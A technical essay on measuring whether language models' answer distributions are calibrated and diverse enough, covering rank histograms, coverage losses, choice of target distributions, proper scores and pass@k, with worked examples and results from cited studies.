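Weather maps and stories, unlike temperatures, have no natural order, so a pre-rank function turns each outcome into a number for sorting. *Assessing the Calibration of High-Dimensional Ensemble Forecasts Using Rank Histograms* (Thorarinsdottir, Scheuerer and Heinz, 2013) proposes two such functions for forecasts with many parts, such as a temperature curve over several days. The average rank sorts the curves at each time and averages each curve's ranks. The band depth measures how close each curve is to the middle of the set at each time and averages those values.

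A U-shaped histogram of average ranks still means that the forecasts have too little variety. Band depth gives low ranks to outlying curves, so a forecast produces too many low ranks if it is either too narrow or off to one side.

An older pre-rank counts the curves that lie below a given curve at every time point. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues tested it on ensembles of 19 members with half the correct spread. With 15 points per curve, the rank histogram was almost flat because the curves crossed so often that most had the same pre-rank, and these ties were broken at random. Evaluators should therefore report how many ties they broke.

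In *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger (2023) point out that pre-ranks can be almost any function of almost any kind of outcome. They recommend simple ones that each measure one property, such as the average of a wind map or how similar neighbouring points are. On five-day wind forecasts for central Europe, the chart for average wind looked fairly flat, but the chart for similarity showed that neighbouring points in the forecasts differed far too much. A standard correction evened out the band-depth chart without fixing this.

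If a pre-rank uses the whole set of answers, it must treat the reference exactly like the samples. Allen and colleagues found that a pre-rank based on the energy score gave almost the same chart for every kind of error, because the reference was not part of the ensemble used to calculate the pre-rank. An evaluator can easily make the same mistake with text by sorting answers by their average distance from the nine samples. Each sample is at distance zero from itself, which lowers its average by a ninth, so the reference looks like an outlier even if the model is perfect. The evaluator should instead use each answer's average distance from the other nine in the full set of ten.

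### Pre-ranks for text

Nobody appears to have published a rank histogram of human references among a language model's samples, so this use of the method is a proposal. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest published test, which compares two language models to check whether a commercial service runs the open-weight model it advertises. For each of 100 prompts, the test ranks one response from the service among 100 from the auditor's own copy of the model.

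The test sorts responses by "log-rank", the average logarithm of each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens. Log-rank separated two models better than the four other candidates did. The test was often better than competing tests at detecting a model compressed to 4-bit numbers, but it could not reliably detect 8-bit compression. To use log-rank with human references, an evaluator would need a model that can process supplied text.

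The table shows how four pre-ranks would perform on the example prompt. Matched has a flat histogram under all four. "Distance" is 0 for equal answers and 1 for different ones.

| Number used for sorting | Collapsed | Even | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | U-shaped | Sloping | Sloping |
| Probability under the model | 640 in the lowest bar | Flat | Flat |
| Average distance to the other answers | 640 in the highest bar | Flat | Flat |
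| Validity (1 or 0) | Flat | Flat | Sloping |

Ranking by probability under the model detects the flaw in Collapsed but not in Even or Careless. Even gives each valid answer a probability of 0.25, so the reference always ties with all nine samples. The flaw in Careless is missed for the same reason, although a fifth of its answers are wrong. Average distance also misses both flaws, because both models spread their probability evenly and no answer is more isolated than another on average. Checking validity detects the flaw in Careless. Only length detects the flaw in Even, because D happens to differ in length from the more common answers.

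*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* uses a related check that compares only the average log-probability of a model's own text with that of human text. Even would also pass this check.

Length is easy to measure exactly, and it can reveal when a model's stories are all about the same length. But it doesn't measure content, so a model that retells one plot at suitably varied lengths passes. A developer could also game the check by telling the model to vary the length of its stories.

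A rated quality such as formality is closer to what readers notice, but noisy ratings make a model's lack of variety harder to detect. Suppose the formality of human answers has a standard deviation of 1, the model's has a standard deviation of 0.5, and both follow a normal distribution with the same mean. With nine samples and a perfect rater, 24% of references fall in each end bar, compared with the 10% expected if the two distributions matched. If the rater's error on each answer also has a standard deviation of 1, the share drops to 14%. A rater who favours machine-written text would make the histogram slope even if the model were perfect.

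An answer's average embedding distance from the others can reveal a model whose answers repeat one idea, since the reference will often be the most isolated answer. But it can miss a model whose answers are both too scattered and off the subject. For example, if the human embeddings have variance V, the model's have variance 2V, and the two averages are √V apart, then the mean squared distance is 4V both between two samples and between a sample and the reference. The reference is then no more isolated than the samples on average.

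Formatting can spoil any of these comparisons. Zhu and colleagues found that one service left out the space at the start of each response. A rival test that compares characters flagged this service every time, but only 21% of the time after the researchers restored the space. The rank test flagged it 19% of the time with the space still missing. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues pass each real video through the model's compression software so that real and generated videos have the same defects. For text, the evaluator should at least remove headings, bullet points and stock opening phrases from both samples and references. If a program cannot measure one of the ten answers, the evaluator should drop the whole prompt, because replacing only the failed sample would break the symmetry between samples and reference.

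### When a flat chart is misleading

A model can produce a flat rank histogram even if its answers don't depend on the prompt. If it draws its answers from the pool of all human answers to all the prompts, its samples and the references have the same overall distribution, so every rank is equally likely. A climatological forecaster, who always issues the long-run distribution of outcomes, gets a flat histogram for the same reason.

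Opposite errors can also cancel. If a model's stories are too alike for children's prompts, which gives a U shape, and too varied for crime prompts, which gives a hump, the combined histogram can be flat. Heinrich cites a 2001 warning about this and adds that rank histograms are for diagnosis, not for choosing between models.

Separate charts for different kinds of prompts can expose both problems. In Gneiting and colleagues' simulation of the climatological forecaster, 75% of outcomes fall in the upper half of the forecast when μ, the state of the atmosphere, is positive. A chart of only those occasions therefore slopes.

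The evaluator must choose the groups by prompt, not by reference. *Weighted verification tools to evaluate univariate and multivariate forecasts* (Allen, Bhend and colleagues, 2022) explains that judging forecasts only when a disaster has happened rewards a forecaster who always predicts disaster, and that this also affects calibration checks. If an evaluator charted only the example prompts with D as the reference, 65% of them would fall in the top bar for Matched, although nothing is wrong with Matched.

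Using several pre-ranks can help detect more errors, but it also raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest correction is to divide the significance level by the number of pre-ranks, so with four pre-ranks each test uses 1.25% instead of 5%. Allen, Ziegel and Ginsbourger also describe a test that an evaluator can check after every new case, which would suit a commercial service that may change without notice. The test starts with an evidence value of 1. After each case, the evaluator multiplies this value by M + 1 times the new rank's probability, as estimated from earlier ranks. With nine samples (M = 9), a rank with an estimated probability of 0.2 doubles the evidence value. For a single pre-rank, the evaluator can reject calibration at the 5% level once the value reaches 20.

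A proper score is the best way to detect a model that ignores the prompt. In the same simulation, the average CRPS (lower is better) is 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, who knows μ, and 0.80 for the climatological forecaster.

Liu, Wu and colleagues apply both checks to 11 video models, using 200 real driving scenes and 16 generated videos per scene. They measure quantities such as the distance to the car ahead. The real value should fall outside the range of the 16 samples 11.8% of the time (2/17), but it did so 28% to 61% of the time. Because this rate depends on the number of samples, they also divide the average distance between two samples by the average distance from a sample to reality. This ratio should be 1 but ranged from 0.36 to 0.79. Nine models still had a better CRPS than a climatological forecast, which would have passed the rank test that all 11 failed. So most of the models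 used information from the scene, but their samples covered too narrow a range of outcomes.

### A coverage test that can train a model

Rank histograms are closely related to coverage tests, which check how often the outcome falls in a region to which the model gives a certain probability. For example, the range of nine samples should contain the reference 80% of the time. (Some work on language models, such as *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026), uses "coverage" for the chance that a set of answers contains an acceptable one.)

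*Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference* (Lemos, Coogan and colleagues, 2023) introduced TARP, a coverage test that needs only samples. The evaluator picks an anchor point for each case and finds the share of samples that are closer to the anchor than the true outcome is. For a correct model, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. TARP is in effect a rank histogram that uses distance from the anchor as the pre-rank.

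Remy, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss*, turned this test into a loss, a number that training software tries to reduce. For a rule ψ that assigns an anchor to each case, let F_ψ(α) be the fraction of cases in which the share is at most α. The loss, called TARP-CvM, is

average over rules ψ of ∫ [F_ψ(α) − α]² dα, with α running from 0 to 1.

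Whether a wrong model can go undetected depends on the rules for choosing anchors. If every case has the same anchor, a model that ignores its input can have a loss of zero. Letting the anchor depend on the input is not enough, because errors can still cancel across inputs. Remy and colleagues give an example with two equally common inputs. At α = 0.5, F_ψ should be 0.5, but one rule gives 0.7 for the first input and 0.3 for the second, so the average is correct. A second rule gives 0.6 and 0.4, which also averages 0.5. Using the first rule for the first input and the second rule for the second gives an average of (0.7 + 0.4)/2 = 0.55, which reveals the error.

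The method therefore splits the inputs at random into two groups, uses a different anchor rule for each, and repeats this many times. Remy and colleagues prove that if the anchors and splits can fall anywhere, the loss is zero only when the model is correct for almost every input. The proof assumes continuous outcomes with a positive probability density everywhere. It also requires computing the squared error for each rule separately and then averaging, because pooling all the cases first would let errors cancel again.

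The new loss was tested on three problems in which a model reconstructs images from incomplete measurements. All the models were overconfident at first. On an independent measure of calibration, where a correct model scores 0.67, they scored between 0.51 and 0.61. Only the new loss brought the score within chance variation of 0.67 on all three problems. On one of them, it gave a score of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for training with the energy score and 0.57 for a CRPS applied to each pixel.

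On medical scans, the energy score had the lowest coverage error, while the new loss did better on the independent measure. But that advantage depended on generating each image in 20 steps, as in training. With 100 or 500 steps, the model trained with the new loss scored worse than one trained without it. Remy and colleagues suspect that training had partly compensated for errors in the 20-step procedure instead of correcting the model.

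The loss works only if small changes in the model produce smooth changes in its samples. Sampled tokens do not change smoothly, so developers could not apply the loss directly to an ordinary language model. But an evaluator could easily use the idea as a test. They could sort the samples and the reference by distance from an anchor text, using one kind of anchor for some prompts and another kind for the rest, and repeat this with many random splits of the prompts.

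## Which spread of answers counts as right

Proper scores reward a model for matching a target distribution, so someone has to choose the target. That choice can decide whether a model looks biased. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six leading models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. Depending on the model, between 77% and 100% of the characters were women. Women make up 33.0% of current US chief executives and 49.8% of US residents. A model that made 40% of its characters women would have too many women if the target were current chief executives, and too few if it were all residents.

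Zheng and colleagues distinguish a reference, which is a description of a population, from a target, which is how a model's answers should be distributed. To turn a reference into a target, an evaluator must decide what the evaluation is for, whose representation counts, how to weight those people and which data to use. In a test of 51,840 generated characters, the researchers changed the target from population shares to equal shares for every category of race, religion or sexual orientation. This changed a model's distance from the target, on a scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.28 to 0.36 in each comparison, even though its answers stayed the same.

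The choice of target also affects the ranking on the example prompt. The table gives average Brier scores for the usual target and for an even spread over the four valid answers.

| | Target (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0) | Target (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Even | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Careless | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Collapsed | −0.20 | −0.50 |

If the even spread is right, Matched is no better than Careless, which is wrong a fifth of the time.

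### The distribution of human answers

The best argument for using human answers as the target is that an evaluator can sample references from them without listing the valid answers or knowing their probabilities, and a proper score needs only those samples. Human answers also show how much freedom a prompt leaves, which differs greatly between tasks.

Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023), in *What Comes Next?*, compared models with people on four tasks, using data with at least five human answers for each input. The tasks were translating 500 English sentences into German, simplifying 2,000 sentences, writing stories for 759 prompts from a Reddit forum and replying in 1,028 conversations. For each input, they subtracted the average distance between the human answers from the average distance between a model's samples. They measured distance by shared words, shared grammatical patterns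 and the cosine between embeddings.

Compared with people, the translation model varied far too little and the simplification model somewhat too little, while the story and dialogue models varied moderately too much. Ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in six ways, but all ten of the model's samples used the same German phrase. In dialogue, much of the extra variety came from poor answers. When someone had to take a business call, one of the model's replies was "You don't need a business call. You need a friend", while people all replied with something like "Sure! Go ahead."

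The story model was a version of GPT-2 without the post-training that now causes much of the collapse. Newer models err in the opposite direction, writing stories that are too alike. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) gave prompts from the same forum to ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. A program compared one story with two others on the same prompt and picked the one with the more similar narrative. When one of the two came from the same model as the first story, the program picked it 80% to 90% of the time for most models. When people wrote the first story and one of the other two, the program picked the human story only 30.8% of the time. A model's story is thus usually closer to a human story than another person's is, so a score that rewarded only closeness to a reference would favour the models' uniform plots.

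Collapse is not universal. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) measured 67 linguistic features and found that models varied less than people in four kinds of text but more in spoken conversation. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the chance that two of a model's answers agree by the chance that two human answers agree. A ratio above 1 means the model repeats itself too much. On survey questions, three of four small models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the paper measured program similarity instead of exact agreement, the four models' ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64.

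A model can have the right amount of variety and still give answers at the wrong rates. Suppose a model reverses the target's probabilities on the example prompt, giving A 10% of the time and D 40%. Its ratio is exactly 1, but its Brier score is only 0.10.

Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, therefore compared how often people and models gave each answer. They wrote 101 questions about everyday situations, such as what tool someone uses to put cheese on a pizza, and collected 100 human answers to each. They discarded wrong answers, grouped the rest by meaning and matched each model's answers to the groups. The score was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the amount by which a model's average logarithmic score falls short of the target's, so 0 is a perfect match. On the test questions, 30 further human answers per question scored 0.06 and the best model scored 0.61.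 The models date from 2023 or earlier.

To avoid infinite scores, Cheng and colleagues added one imaginary answer to every group. This adjustment makes the score depend on the number of samples. On the example prompt, Collapsed would score 1.52 with 100 samples but 0.40 with 10, so a developer could make a collapsed model look better by sampling it less.

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, studied Harry Potter fan fiction, where the possible answers are too varied for a fixed list of groups. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters each wrote 2,000 stories at a temperature of 0.3 and another 2,000 at 1. The prompt specified only the fictional world and a length of 200 to 250 words. For comparison, the researchers took 4,000 human texts of that length from a fan fiction archive and split them at random into 2,000 references and 2,000 held-out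 texts, repeating the split 50 times. They embedded every text and counted a reference as covered if its distance to at least one model story was no more than the median distance from a human text to its 15th-nearest human neighbour.

The models covered 46.7% of the references on average, while the held-out human texts covered 88.5%. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1 increased the models' coverage from 39.9% to 53.4%. All 20,000 model stories together covered about 69%, which is still a smaller share than 2,000 human texts covered. Yet 96.6% of the model stories lay close to some reference, compared with 89.9% of the held-out human texts. The models mostly wrote typical fan fiction and missed the unusual kinds. For the model with the best coverage, 89% of the covered texts mentioned a character from the books, compared with 60% of the missed ones. The missed texts were about twice as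 likely as the covered ones to include characters from outside the series.

Some of this gap may come from how the comparison was set up. People wrote their texts for other fans, not in reply to the researchers' prompt, and the models tested are well behind current ones. Coverage also ignores how often a model gives each kind of answer, because one nearby story is enough to cover a reference. On the example prompt, 2,000 samples from Matched, Even or Careless would almost certainly cover every reference.

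### Objections to copying people

People make mistakes, and a proper score rewards a model for reproducing them. If people gave X a tenth of the time on the example prompt and gave the other answers in the same proportions as before, the best model would also give X a tenth of the time. Matched, which never gives X, would have a Brier score 0.013 below the best. The evaluator can fix this by removing invalid answers from the references, as Cheng and colleagues did. But if the evaluator also removed a model's invalid answers, Careless would become identical to Even.

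Prejudice is harder to remove because it can lie in the proportions of the answers. An invented chief executive can be a man or a woman without being an error, so checking answers one by one cannot correct an imbalance between the two. An evaluator can instead give references different weights. If 33% of the references describe women and the target is 49.8%, each reference describing a woman counts about 1.5 times and each one describing a man about 0.75 times. The score is then proper for the new target, but the evaluator has to justify that target by something other than how people answer.

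The target also depends on who writes the answers. The people in Cheng and colleagues' study were all English speakers in the United States. Most of them might say that people boil water for tea or cooking, whereas people without clean water might say that boiling kills germs. How evaluators collect the answers matters too. Giulianelli and colleagues point out that one person asked for several answers may strain for variety, while separate people may all write the first thing that comes to mind. Evaluators have to choose some pool of writers, but they can describe it and repeat the scoring with another. If the models rank in the same order both times, the choice of pool matters less.

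*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) notes that variety between people reflects real differences in interpretation, whereas repeated samples from one model vary around a single judgment. Some critics may therefore ask why one model should imitate a crowd. The best argument that it should is that a widely used model answers many people, so its answers together replace work by many writers. Its variety then matters even if no individual writer is that varied.

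Another objection is that one reference shows little about a prompt. If the only reference for "Name a tree" is an oak, we can't tell whether people say oak every time or a third of the time. A proper score can still rank models by averaging over many prompts, but identifying the prompts on which a model has collapsed takes many references for each prompt. With ten human answers, an estimate of D's share on the example prompt has a standard error of 0.09, almost as large as the share itself, compared with 0.03 for 100 answers. Cheng and colleagues calculated that 100 answers keep the divergence from the true distribution below 0.2 with 95% confidence if there are at most eight groups.

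### An even spread over the valid answers

If several answers are equally good, a model has no reason to favour one of them, so one standard is an even spread across them. This standard doesn't depend on which people an evaluator asks. It suits a request for a random city, and it gives uncommon answers the same chance as common ones, which people and models may not do. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its datasets contain many valid answers that no tested model ever produced, and that models asked for a proof often gave only one strategy, such as Euclid's, when many others exist. Banayeeanzade and colleagues base an entropy measure of variety on the assumption that all valid responses are equally preferred.

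This target depends heavily on how the evaluator divides the answers. If D on the example prompt has two versions and the evaluator counts them separately, each answer's share falls to 0.2, and the two versions of D together get 0.4 instead of 0.25. Zheng and colleagues raise the same problem with equal shares for demographic categories, because splitting a category increases the total share of the people in it. For stories, an even spread is possible only if the evaluator limits their number, and most valid stories of a given length may be ones that nobody would choose to read.

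An even spread works best when a prompt asks for a random choice from a known list. For "Name a tree", a model with an even spread would name an obscure tropical species as often as an oak, which few users would expect.

### A distribution stated in the prompt

When a user asks for a fair coin flip, the request specifies the right distribution. The evaluator can use the stated probabilities in the formula instead of reference answers, which removes the noise from sampling references. Matching the stated distribution can also matter to people who never see the prompt. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) warns that a biased model can distort simulated surveys and make tie-breaks unfair.

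Models often fail this test. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that stating the distribution can make the bias worse. For a choice between two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%, the natural logarithm of the ratio between them should be 0.85, but it was 6.50 without the stated distribution and 14.75 with it. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models flipped a nearly fair coin in one language and collapsed in another, so an evaluator should test every language that users will write in. Developers can train models to do better, as *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) reports.

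Few prompts state a complete distribution. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) describes earlier work in which users specify only one property of the responses, such as the share of stories that contain a male name. Very different sets of stories could meet that requirement, so the evaluator can score the stated property exactly but needs another target for the stories' other properties.

### The spread that serves users

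Matching the spread of people's answers may not serve a user's purpose. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, treat covering the valid answers and matching a population as separate aims. Someone choosing a story or testing scientific hypotheses may want many different options, including rare ones, while someone simulating a survey wants answers in the same proportions as the population's. Giulianelli and colleagues used human variety as their target, but they also say that the desirable amount of variety may differ between applications.

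This aim doesn't always favour variety. Suppose each user wants one particular answer to the example prompt, these wishes follow the target distribution, and each user asks once. Collapsed satisfies 40% of users and Matched only 30%. Variety helps when users ask again, since Collapsed will never satisfy the other 60%, or when an answer loses value as others receive it. For example, a shop name is less useful if the model has already given it to ten other shops. An evaluator who claims to measure what serves users therefore has to state how many answers each user sees and whether repeats across users do harm.

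This target's main weakness is that evaluators can't draw a reference from "the most useful spread". They have to infer it from ratings or choices, and rating answers one at a time can reward collapse. Usefulness therefore works better as a reason for choosing among the other targets. A stated distribution should take priority. An even spread suits random choices from a known list. For open-ended writing, human answers with the invalid ones removed are usually the most workable target.

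### When variety outweighs validity

With any of these targets, a score can still seem too lenient towards invalid answers. On the example prompt, Careless has a Brier score of 0.20 and Collapsed has −0.20, although Careless gives an invalid answer a fifth of the time and Collapsed never does. Someone who asks only once would have good reason to prefer Collapsed.

The Brier score penalizes excess probability on an invalid answer no more than the same excess on a valid one. Careless gives the invalid answer X 0.2 too much probability, while Collapsed gives the valid answer A 0.6 too much.

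The energy score can make it worse by placing invalid answers farther away. Let the distance between different valid answers be 1 and the distance from X to any valid answer be c. A sample from Careless matches the reference with probability 0.2, is a different valid answer with probability 0.6 and is X with probability 0.2. Its mean distance to the reference is 0.6 + 0.2c. Two samples are different valid answers with probability 0.48, and exactly one of them is X with probability 0.32, so half their mean distance is 0.24 + 0.16c. The losses, where lower is better, are

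Careless: (0.6 + 0.2c) − (0.24 + 0.16c) = 0.36 + 0.04c

Collapsed: 0.60 − 0 = 0.60

Collapsed scores better only if c exceeds 6. The score remains strictly proper at such distances, but the evaluator can't rely on ordinary embeddings to produce them. Embeddings scaled to length 1 are at most 2 apart, and a false statement may lie very close to a true one. The evaluator would need a separate judge of validity and have to set c by hand.

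Even a large c adds only a small penalty for rare errors. If a model gives the invalid answer X with probability e, X's distance from the reference adds ec to the loss. But the score also rewards variety, and X's distance from the model's valid answers lowers the loss by e(1 − e)c. This leaves a penalty of e²c, so halving the share of invalid answers cuts the penalty to a quarter.

The next table shows how much more a model loses than the target if it keeps the valid answers in the right proportions but sometimes gives X. This excess is exactly e²(c − 0.35). For comparison, Even's excess is 0.025 because it gives the valid answers in the wrong proportions.

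| Invalid share | c = 1 | c = 6 | c = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.026 | 0.226 | 3.99 |
| 10% | 0.0065 | 0.057 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.00007 | 0.0006 | 0.010 |

With two samples per prompt, c affects the estimated score only when both samples are invalid, just as a wild sample worsens the two-sample fair CRPS only when the other sample is also wild. So in a test with 1,000 prompts and a 1% error rate, the choice of c would probably make no difference.

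The harm to users usually grows in proportion to the invalid share, not its square. An evaluator can account for this by subtracting a fixed multiple of the invalid share from the Brier score. If the target contains only valid answers, it incurs no penalty and still gets the best score. On the example prompt, a multiple above 2 puts Collapsed ahead of Careless. The evaluator still has to decide how much loss of variety is as bad as one error.

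A separate limit on invalid output avoids that trade-off. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018), Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues look for the model that best covers the target among those that almost never produce invalid output. They assume that the target is valid, and suggest removing invalid examples from the sample if it isn't. *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case* (2024) also uses a limit on the invalid share, separate from the limit on how badly the model may fit the data.

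Models need to be scored on coverage as well as validity. Hanneke and colleagues imagine a model trained on poems by four-year-olds and articles from a mathematics journal. If unrealistic output is penalized heavily, the model may do best by writing only children's poems, which are easier to get right. They measure coverage with a logarithmic loss, capped so that missing one example can't make it infinite. But the cap can also reward collapse. On the example prompt, if the cap is below about 3.25 in natural logarithms, the best-scoring distribution never gives D. The Brier score doesn't have this problem and can rank the models that pass the threshold.

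With a limit of 1% on invalid answers, Careless fails, and the Brier score ranks the others in the order Matched, Even, Collapsed. The evaluator can pool samples from all the prompts and needs no references to check validity. If 300 independent samples contain no invalid answer, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the invalid rate is below 1%. But a good model with a true rate of 0.5% would pass that test only 22% of the time. If the test instead allowed up to 12 invalid answers in 2,000 samples, the same model would pass 79% of the time, while a model at exactly 1% would pass only 4% of the time.

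The judge's mistakes matter more with a threshold than with the Brier score. If a judge wrongly rejects 2% of valid answers, even a perfect model will usually fail a 1% limit. The evaluator should measure that error rate on answers that people have checked, and correct for it. A threshold also ignores differences below the limit, so it makes sense to report the invalid share as well. Where each invalid answer does serious harm, a threshold is still better, because variety can't compensate for exceeding it. A proportional penalty suits brainstorming better, since users can easily discard bad suggestions.

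## pass@k and best-of-k scores

A programmer who asks a model for a function needs one version that works, and may be happy to try several. Evaluators usually score such tasks with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k samples is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The evaluator averages this over all the problems in a test.

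Because the evaluator doesn't know p, the simplest approach is to draw k samples and see whether any of them succeeds, but one yes or no per problem is a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw n samples, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones and compute

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no success. Any one group is a set of k independent attempts, so it contains no success with probability (1 − p)^k. The share has the same average, even though the groups overlap, so the estimate is unbiased.

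Suppose two of ten samples are correct and k is 5. Of the 252 possible groups of five, 56 contain no correct sample, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the formula for pass@k gives only 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average. It is equivalent to drawing from the ten samples with replacement, so the same failure can count twice, much as the uncorrected Brier score compares a sample with itself. With n samples, an unbiased estimate exists only for k up to n, because pass@k is a polynomial of degree k in p.

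### What a user with a checker gets

Pass@k is best suited to tasks where a checker exists and the user can make several attempts. Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's Codex models on 164 hand-written programming problems with unit tests, which run a program and check its output. One version solved 37.7% of the problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, at least one sample passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. A developer who has the tests can run all 100 programs and keep one that passes, so pass@100 measures what that developer gets. Without tests, the developer has to choose a program some other way, and choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token solved 44.5% of the problems.

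Best-of-k scores extend pass@k to graded ratings. The evaluator rates k samples and records the highest rating, so pass@k is the special case in which every rating is 0 or 1. Best-of-k scores favour models whose quality varies. Suppose one model's stories always earn a 7, while another's earn a 5 or a 9 with equal probability. Both average 7, but the second model's best of four averages 8.75. Best-of-four is the right score if a reader will look at all four stories and keep the best, but not if the reader will see only one.

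Taking the best result also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge gives ten noisy ratings to the same story, the highest will be too high by an average of 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the best story with one set of ratings and scoring it with a new set. Similarly, if a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers, a model that is never right will pass 63% of the problems at k = 100.

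### Scores that ignore collapse

On the example prompt, Collapsed, Matched and Even all have a pass@k of 1 at every k if the checker accepts any valid answer. Careless scores 0.80 at k = 1 and 0.9997 at k = 5. So pass@k doesn't distinguish Collapsed, which has no variety, from Matched and Even, and by k = 5 it barely distinguishes these three from Careless, which gives wrong answers a fifth of the time.

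Guessing can also produce a high score. Picking at random among four options gives a pass@k of 0.94 at k = 10. For this reason, *INFUSER* (2026) excludes multiple-choice tests from its pass@k comparisons. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32, since more attempts give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the right answer. That limit helps only if there are many possible answers. Even with 30, random guessing scores 0.66 at k = 32.

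### When only a hidden reference counts

An evaluator can make the score depend on variety by accepting only a hidden reference drawn from the target distribution. The score is then the chance that at least one of k samples equals the reference:

Σ Q(y) × [1 − (1 − P(y))^k], summed over all answers y

At k = 1, this is single-reference matching. If the answers users want follow the target distribution, the score is also the share of users who find the answer they want among k independent samples.

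| k | Collapsed | Matched | Even | Careless | Best possible distribution | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0.200 | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 0.360 | (0.54, 0.38, 0.08, 0, 0) | 0.531 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.729 | 0.684 | 0.590 | (0.39, 0.33, 0.24, 0.04, 0) | 0.733 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.893 | (0.30, 0.28, 0.24, 0.18, 0) | 0.951 |
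| 20 | 0.400 | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.988 | (0.27, 0.26, 0.25, 0.22, 0) | 0.997 |

At k = 4, Matched beats Even by 0.73 to 0.68. Even takes the lead at k = 8 and is ahead by 0.944 to 0.933 at k = 10. From k = 18, Careless also beats Matched, because it gives D twice as often and its invalid answers barely lower its score with that many attempts.

To find the best distribution, consider moving a little probability to an answer y. The score rises at the rate

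k × Q(y) × (1 − P(y))^(k−1)

At the optimum, this rate is the same for every answer the model gives. Otherwise, moving probability from an answer with a lower rate to one with a higher rate would improve the score. So 1 − P(y) is proportional to Q(y)^(−1/(k−1)) for these answers.

For k = 2, this means 1 − P(y) = a/Q(y) for some constant a. Including D would give it a negative probability, so the best distribution leaves it out. The values of 1 − P(y) for A, B and C must then add up to 2, which makes a about 0.185 and gives the probabilities in the table. For k = 10, the exponent is only −1/9, so large differences in Q produce small differences in P. As k grows, the optimum approaches an even spread over every answer people give, however rarely.

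The score therefore favours models with sharper answers than the target at small k and flatter ones at large k. For this target, Matched does not score best at any k. The score is proper only when there are two possible answers and k is 2. At k = 2, it lacks the deduction for repeated misses that makes the two-sample Brier count strictly proper.

A developer can game the score by choosing a temperature to suit k. If each answer is a single token, raising Matched's temperature from 1 to 2 increases its score at k = 10 from 0.933 to 0.950, and lowering it from 1 to 0.5 increases its score at k = 2 from 0.50 to 0.52. Temperature affects ordinary pass@k similarly. For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

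If users actually look at ten samples and want one particular answer, the flatter distribution serves them better than the target does, so the score should reward it. But the score then measures how well the model serves those users, not whether its diversity is calibrated, and the evaluator has to choose k based on how people use the model. Choosing k after seeing the results can decide which model wins. *What Broke & Why* (2026) advises developers to report pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about capability, and never to switch between them without saying so.

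### Base models that overtake their trained versions

The most prominent dispute about pass@k concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this training, software samples a model's answers to problems, checks them and makes the correct ones more likely, which usually raises pass@1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models scored higher at small k, but the base models overtook them at large k. On Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128.

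The curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90% on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. The trained model's pass@1 is 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the base model. But the trained model's pass@k can never exceed 0.5, while the base model's exceeds 0.5 once k reaches 14.

Yue and colleagues followed one model through training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, and tested it on 821 competition problems it had not trained on:

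| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the gain in pass@1 and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by another 3.2 points but lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

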